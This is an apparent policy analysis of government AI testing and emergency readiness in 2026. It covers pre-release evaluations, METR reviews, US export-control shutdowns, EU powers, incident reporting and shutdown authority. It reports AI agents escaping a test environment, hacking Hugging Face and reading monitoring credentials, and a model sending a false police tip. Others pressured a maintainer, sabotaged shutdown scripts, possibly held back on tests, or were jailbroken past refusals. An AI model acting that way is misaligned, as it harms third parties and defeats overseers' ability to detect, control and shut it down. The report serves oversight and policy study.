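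3. They run automated tests. One might ask the model to break into a practice network, and another to copy itself to a second computer. The British institute has published its software for this, called Inspect, so that anyone can use it.
4. Specialists then probe the model by hand, for example by looking for wordings that get past its refusals.
5. The institute sends its findings to the company, which decides what to fix and whether to go ahead. The institute also briefs its own government.
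6. After the release, the institute may test the model again.

When a model refuses a request, testers learn little about what it can do, so a version without safeguards is more useful to them, if the company will provide one. Testers usually can't copy the model, inspect all its training data or watch how the company's own staff use it. The company may also change the model after the test.

Positive results are therefore more reliable than negative ones. Breaking into the practice network shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers ran out of time, or because it recognised the test and held back.

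Testing before release also misses models that a company never releases. In July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff used its most capable model, and the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack were also unreleased. A check a few weeks before the public launch could come too late to guard against loss of control, because a lab may already have used the model for months to write code and run experiments.

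If the British institute objects to a release, it can tell the company and warn ministers, but nobody has to act on its advice. It could also publish its concerns, but a company that disliked the publicity might refuse to let the institute test its next model, so the institute has some reason to be tactful. CAISI is in much the same position, although other parts of the US government can act on what it finds.

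### How much outside reviewers depend on the company

The best public evidence about access comes from METR, a nonprofit outside government that evaluates advanced AI. METR explains unusually clearly what companies have shown it and which parts of its reviews they could remove.

METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. For the review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, saw a draft internal review, and received answers to about two dozen questions. It could also add its own measurements of the model, so it didn't have to rely entirely on Anthropic's.

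METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) then published an updated review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version of the report. The objection seems to have improved Anthropic's report, but the model was already on sale.

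Anthropic argued in its next risk report, in August 2026, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of mid-July. METR assessed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

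Jurkovic and colleagues based this relatively lightweight review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but examples missing from the public version still led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public version, including nearly every legislator, would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

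Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method after the company commented. The publication of such a critical review suggests that Anthropic didn't use its veto to protect its reputation here. But a veto makes a series of reviews harder to interpret, since the public may never hear of one that a company blocks.

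In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different part of the August report. This time Anthropic had shared extensive internal data as well as the private version of the report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the underlying investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

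A government would want that kind of warning before an intelligence explosion, and METR needed internal data to give it. But readers can't fully check how METR reached its conclusions about risk, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced them. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR researchers the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security company, called this exactly the oversight people had been asking for. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the researchers to bank examiners, and Krell noted that large banks have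 whole teams of examiners.

Krell is probably right that six people will miss a good deal, but they can look at things that a hundred outside testers can't, such as internal incident reports. A more important difference is that bank examiners have a legal right to stay when the bank wants them to leave. Anthropic invited METR, and nothing obliges other labs to do the same. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the less intrusive pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies.

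### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The order put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of developing classified tests of AI's cyber abilities. A model that scores above a set level becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

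The 30 days end when the company shares the model with its "trusted partners", as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. The public usually gets the model later, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order, and Lawfare quotes Sam Altman saying it "gets the balance right".

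An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, objected that a voluntary scheme can't bind the developer "who would rather not be bound". The order also defines the models it covers narrowly, so one that was excellent at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without using the voluntary scheme. On 12 June its export-control bureau told Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, which was on general release, and to Mythos 5, a more restricted model. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it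 suspended both models for everyone.

The concern was misuse, because researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to perform hacking tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter. A White House official told Politico anonymously that export controls had been "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Outsiders can't judge between these accounts, because the government disclosed no specific threat.

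National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes the legal instrument, an unpublished letter that required Anthropic to get an export licence before making the models available to any foreign person anywhere. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

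The episode shows that the US government can take a model away from the public within hours, without a new law. But export controls are a poor tool against loss of control because they only restrict who may use a model. Anthropic's American staff could have kept running both models throughout, and a ban on foreign users would have done little to stop a model from escaping the company's own computers.

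### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release, so on 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events add up to a licensing system, in which the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) reached the same conclusion. The Center is on the left and the Foundation works mainly with conservatives,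 so opposition to Trump doesn't explain the argument.

No rule requires a developer to apply for permission, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. Two cases in one month also provide little basis for describing a system. But for the leading labs, the practical effect seems close to licensing, because a company that refused could lose its foreign customers overnight.

However, it lacks the published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal that normally make a licence fair. The administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August but kept them secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found them still unpublished in mid-October. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

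Some secrecy is reasonable, since published tests of hacking ability could help people train models to pass them. But in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export rules for encryption have long combined public thresholds with classified assessments. The government could similarly publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret.

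The Center for American Progress is more worried about favouritism. A president could delay one company's model and approve a rival's, or give one political party early access, without anyone outside knowing. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

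Secrecy could also weaken the testing bodies. In a letter on 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Any such instruction can't have covered all of them, because CAISI reported in July that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. If the instruction did cover American models, Congress would have lost one of its few independent sources of information on them. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could need the US government's consent, as well as the companies', to get early access.

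The White House moved towards self-regulation on 29 September, when six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal monitoring of their models, a team to check that the monitoring works, and evaluations by outsiders. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called this "self-policing". The accord is voluntary, so it gives CAISI no new powers. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

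### The EU's powers and its shortage of staff

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Acting through its AI Office, it can now:

- require a developer to provide documents and other information
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it, including its source code
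- require the developer to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk
- require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with $40 billion in annual sales could therefore face a fine of up to $1.2 billion. The 7% maximum that some reports give applies only to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act.

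These powers are far clearer than the American ones, and a developer can challenge a fine in court. They are probably also much slower to use. The AI Office might have to request documents, study them, evaluate the model and justify its concern before requiring a company to fix a risk, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the Commerce Department. A developer doesn't need the EU's approval before releasing a model. The rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that stays inside an American lab may fall outside them entirely.

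South Korea also has a binding law, in force since January 2026. Developers of the largest models must manage the models' risks and report the results to the science ministry, which can investigate developers and order corrections. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The country's AI Safety Institute does research and testing but has no enforcement powers. Neither does Singapore's institute, which grew out of a research centre that the government funded with S$50 million in 2022, partly for work on privacy.

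The EU's main problem is hiring people to use its powers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and over 100 responsibilities, and planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year. It had hired some strong researchers for its safety unit, but the unit had no head. The post of lead scientific adviser was also still vacant about nine months after applications closed. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

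Pay is part of the reason. Recent vacancies at the AI Office offered $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The British institute could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people from nearly any country for many of its technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025.

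The office may have filled these posts since then, and it can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. But it would still need its own staff to judge the quality of their work. If the office can't explain convincingly why a model is dangerous, it will struggle to justify ordering the model's withdrawal, and will find it even harder to defend a fine in court against a company with many more specialists.

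## Whether governments could handle an emergency

Governments can act quickly on an AI danger when a lab tells them about it and a remedy already exists. They are much less prepared for losing control of an AI. In the most serious incident of 2026, the victim noticed before any public body did, state laws probably didn't require a report, and no US agency had clear authority to stop the models involved.

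To respond to an AI emergency, somebody has to notice it, tell the government, judge how serious it is, decide who is in charge, contain or shut down the system, and coordinate with other countries. Governments have plans and powers for parts of this, though they designed most of them for other kinds of emergencies.

| | Duty to report an AI incident | Power to stop a model | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
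| US federal government | None | None designed for the purpose | Exercises with AI companies in 2024 |
| California | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None, though the governor has proposed one | The state's emergency office receives the reports |
| UK | None specific to AI | General emergency regulations | AI appears in the 2023 National Risk Register as a long-term risk |
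| EU | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A general plan for large cyberattacks |
| China | Serious network security incidents, within hours | Restrictions on networks in an emergency | AI security appears in the 2025 national emergency plan |

### Noticing that something is wrong

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best test of whether governments could handle an emergency, because both companies published accounts of it. The dates below come from CTech, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) and Arnold and Llerena's legal analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

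| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | The agents get out of their test environment at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| About 20 July | The two companies first discuss the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
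| 23 July | A White House official says the president's technology adviser is monitoring the situation |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI took about ten days after the escape to notice anything. By then, someone had already told the FBI about the attack, according to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), though the FBI probably did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

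OpenAI had some chance to notice sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the agents got into OpenAI's own systems and read stored credentials, including some for its security monitoring tool. An agent with access to monitoring software may be able to interfere with it, so a lab's own alarms shouldn't be the only way to detect a breach.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that detecting such incidents depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Anyone can also run an open model without telling its developer.

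A smaller incident took longer to come to light. In July, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

Government testing can go wrong too. During a test that month by Britain's AI Security Institute, another Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. Like the labs, Britain's most expert public body on AI risk had mistakenly exposed an outsider to the danger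 it was testing for. The institute could, however, stop the test without anyone's permission.

### Telling the government

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

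Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met all the parts of that definition. Jonathan Snow of the state Office of Emergency Services later agreed, telling a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. An anonymous source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before making the attack public, but the company seems to have done so by choice.

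The definition is hard to apply because a company may need a full investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or has become more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law shouldn't make it a condition for reporting. The required reports also contain little more than a date and a short summary. An official would want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the company took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

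*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before governments adopt firmer rules. That aim is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but the law didn't require any evidence about what was probably the most important incident of its first year.

Federal rules are weaker still. The White House's framework for advanced models has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models they haven't released, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials showed the final document to companies at a meeting in August but didn't let anyone photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

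The EU does require reports. Its 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside machines. It is less clear whether these duties cover a model used only inside an American lab. China has the shortest deadlines. Its rules, in force since November 2025, give network operators only hours to report serious security incidents. But those rules are about networks, so they might not cover a model that deceived its developer without disrupting anything.

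California may soon go further. In November, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that companies report more kinds of incident and that the state cut the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The wider scope would probably matter more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI went public about two days after detecting the suspicious activity, so a 48-hour rule would hardly have sped that up. SB 53's deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so shortening it wouldn't help while a false tip goes unnoticed.

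### Judging how serious it is

Officials need to know whether they are dealing with a software fault or the start of a disaster. In September, the UN's scientific panel on AI gave a definition of loss of control that depends on whether humans can "reliably" direct or stop a system, so an official would have to decide during an emergency what "reliably" means. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote that the lack of a definition people can act on is an obstacle to preparing. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

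*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (controls have failed and harm is spreading). The scale tracks seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

The Hugging Face attack could be placed at any of at least three levels on the scale. The agents were taking part in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but that level is for behaviour seen only in research. The attack reached a real company, so level 2, for isolated incidents, fits better. It also caused measurable harm, which is one of the signs of level 4, and it isn't clear whether one sign is enough. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly compare their scale to Britain's terrorism threat levels, which are set by an official body, but nobody has the job of deciding which level of their scale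 applies.

Small incidents are also easy to dismiss one at a time. A former counterterrorism practitioner argued in the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that the signs of a coming disaster are often visible, but nobody puts them together in a way that makes people act. The three July incidents came to light in different ways and involved different authorities. An office that received all such reports could notice, for example, that several incidents had begun in tests with live internet access.

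### Deciding who is in charge

Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyberattack, and the Department of Homeland Security, now through its cybersecurity agency CISA, helps the victims. This arrangement suits a case like Hugging Face fairly well, but it leaves unclear who should deal with the lab whose model is out of control. In practice, a different agency has led each time. The Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's models in June, and the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified tests of models' hacking skills.

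The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is poorly equipped to handle an AI emergency. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes a source who said in May that the agency lacked resources and leadership and had little role in responding to new AI hacking threats.

Britain assigns a lead department to each kind of emergency and brings ministers together in a crisis committee called COBR. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes from AI. The listing does show attention, but it doesn't mean that provincial officials have instructions for dealing with an escaped model.

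Exercises are the usual way to find such gaps. CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024, where more than 50 experts from governments and companies practised sharing information for four hours, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise dealt with threats already visible at the time, though the idea of preparing for a loss of control was not new. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used loss of control as one of three scenarios to study whether the US government could detect and respond to national security threats from AI.

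Outside organisations have run exercises closer to such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises with elements of a loss of control and concluded that policymakers didn't grasp the consequences, although its working group had expected to find this. These exercises can improve a plan, but they don't show that the officials who would carry it out have practised it.

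AI labs also rehearse for emergencies. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams work through possible crises, and that several industry insiders believed a major incident could occur within six to twelve months. Part of this planning concerns how the public and politicians would react, and preparing for that takes different skills from containing a model.

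### Ordering a shutdown

Around the time of President Trump's June order on AI, Representative Lori Trahan said that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). Within two weeks, the Commerce Department had stepped in using export controls. Trahan was still right that no agency had clear authority, because export controls wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, which ran on the company's own computers and had no foreign customers.

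California Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown of a company's AI models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to prepare verified ways to shut their models down. The company would act first, and the state would intervene if the company couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. In late November Newsom asked legislators to pass the plan within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). California has no such power until they do. A "kill switch" bill in Congress hasn't passed either.

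British ministers rejected a dedicated kill switch but already have a much broader power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disrupted communications. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers didn't use this power during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they might be slow to use it over an AI system that hadn't yet hurt anyone. China's Cybersecurity Law similarly lets the authorities restrict networks in an area during a major emergency. The EU's AI Office can order a model's withdrawal, but probably not quickly.

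A government shutdown order would have added little in the July incidents. OpenAI wanted to stop its agents as soon as it knew about them, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations without a government order. Shutdown powers matter when a company refuses to act or insists that nothing is wrong, but in 2026 slow detection was the bigger problem.

A company also has to be able to carry out the order. When the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether models would let their environment shut down partway through a task, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. The trials took place in a closed environment, and o3 couldn't have stopped anyone from unplugging a server. Still, the results support California's plan to make companies demonstrate that they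 can shut their models down.

### Coordinating with other countries

Countries have promised to share information but have few procedures for a joint response. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that sign an agreement, and Arnold and Llerena urge the US to use this provision. Signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but neither the US nor China signed it.

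Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests adapting existing institutions instead of negotiating treaties. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and a UN office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. This would be quicker, but it would help most with familiar kinds of harm, such as a market crash, and least with a model moving between countries.

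### Why the cryptography warning was easier

The government response looked much better in December. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. The companies announced the findings in a joint statement on 5 December, without naming the algorithms or revealing their methods.

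After hearing about the discovery from the Americans, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was valid and saw no immediate threat (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026). It is hard to say exactly how fast the agencies moved without knowing when the labs first told officials, but they gave advice before the public announcement.

Almost every step was easier than it would be in a loss of control. The labs had made the discovery and had little reason to hide it, since it showed what their models could do and embarrassed nobody. Mathematicians could check whether it was correct. The NSA has worked on codes for decades, so it was clear who was in charge. A remedy was also ready, because the weaknesses don't affect the new cryptographic standards that the US published in 2024 to protect against future quantum computers.

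The labs also had nothing to shut down. Officials could take days to think because a mathematical result stays secret until someone who knows it talks or somebody else finds it. An escaped model might use those days to copy itself. The December case is good evidence that labs and governments can share a dangerous secret, but it hardly tests whether they could contain a system acting by itself. The response isn't finished, since replacing cryptography across the internet takes years.

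### If a model ran on unknown machines

Suppose a lab discovers that a copy of its newest model has left its network. Messages from the copy show that it is running, but the lab can't tell on whose machines. The copy has harmed nobody so far, and the lab calls the White House that afternoon.

| Step | What could happen in the US | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The lab searches its records, and cloud companies look for unusual customers | Any clear duty on cloud companies to search |
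| Report | The lab tells officials voluntarily | A state duty to report, unless the deception rule applies |
| Judge severity | The lab and government testers assess what the copy can do | An agreed threshold, and enough public experts |
| Take charge | The FBI investigates any crime, and CISA warns possible victims | A lead agency for a loss of control |
| Contain | The lab shuts down its own copies of the model | Clear authority over other people's machines |
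| Coordinate | Officials telephone allied governments | An agreed procedure, above all with China |

The fifth step is the hardest because nearly all the shutdown powers now under discussion apply to developers, and this developer has already lost control of the copy. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that California's experts acknowledge how difficult it is to disable models on independent outside servers.

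American police have a useful precedent from 2021, when a court let the FBI delete malicious software from hundreds of private computers without asking their owners first. But the FBI knew which computers had the software. Judges might also hesitate if the AI copy had rented its machines and paid the bill, because it would be unclear what crime anyone had committed. Under a 1934 law, the president can close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but can close wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one.

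*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from cases in which it is impossible, and what officials should do next depends on which they face. If the AI needs thousands of advanced chips to run, few places could host it and a search might well succeed. If it can run on a few ordinary servers, deleting every copy may be impossible, and the government would do better to protect the power grid, banks and laboratories from it. That protection takes years to build, so much of it has to be in place before an emergency. Officials would also have to rely on the AI lab to tell them which case they were in, and the lab would have reasons to be optimistic.

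### The case against broad shutdown powers

A government with the power to turn off AI systems could use it wrongly, because officials would have to decide quickly, with little evidence, about systems they barely understand. The June order against Anthropic may have been such a mistake, as the company and many security experts argued.

The order also had drawbacks. Allied governments suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which they were using to find weaknesses in critical systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). A shutdown during a cyberattack could therefore leave defenders without tools they need. Companies outside the US also risk losing AI tools that their main business depends on, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. As more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on AI, shutdowns will do more harm, and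 so could a model that nobody can stop.

The second worry is that a president with the power to shut down AI systems could abuse it by targeting a company that had annoyed the administration, and secrecy would make that hard to prove. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. Three months later another federal department took Anthropic's main product offline. The two decisions may have been unrelated.

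Broad government powers could make incidents harder to detect. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if it can lead to enforcement. A lab that expects to lose billions of dollars by reporting a problem might spend another week confirming it first. This is probably the most serious practical objection to broad powers, since governments learn about most incidents from the companies.

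These arguments are stronger against vague emergency powers than against emergency powers in general. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government could suspend a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. California's proposal would let developers challenge an emergency order in court, though the order would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed.

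The two proposals differ most over when a government may act. The Atlantic Council's test of ongoing harm would guard well against a repeat of the June order, but it would prevent officials from suspending a model that had escaped but not yet caused harm. California's proposal would also allow action on compelling evidence of a serious risk that humans will lose control. That would permit more mistakes, but a government that has to wait for harm may no longer be able to reach the model.
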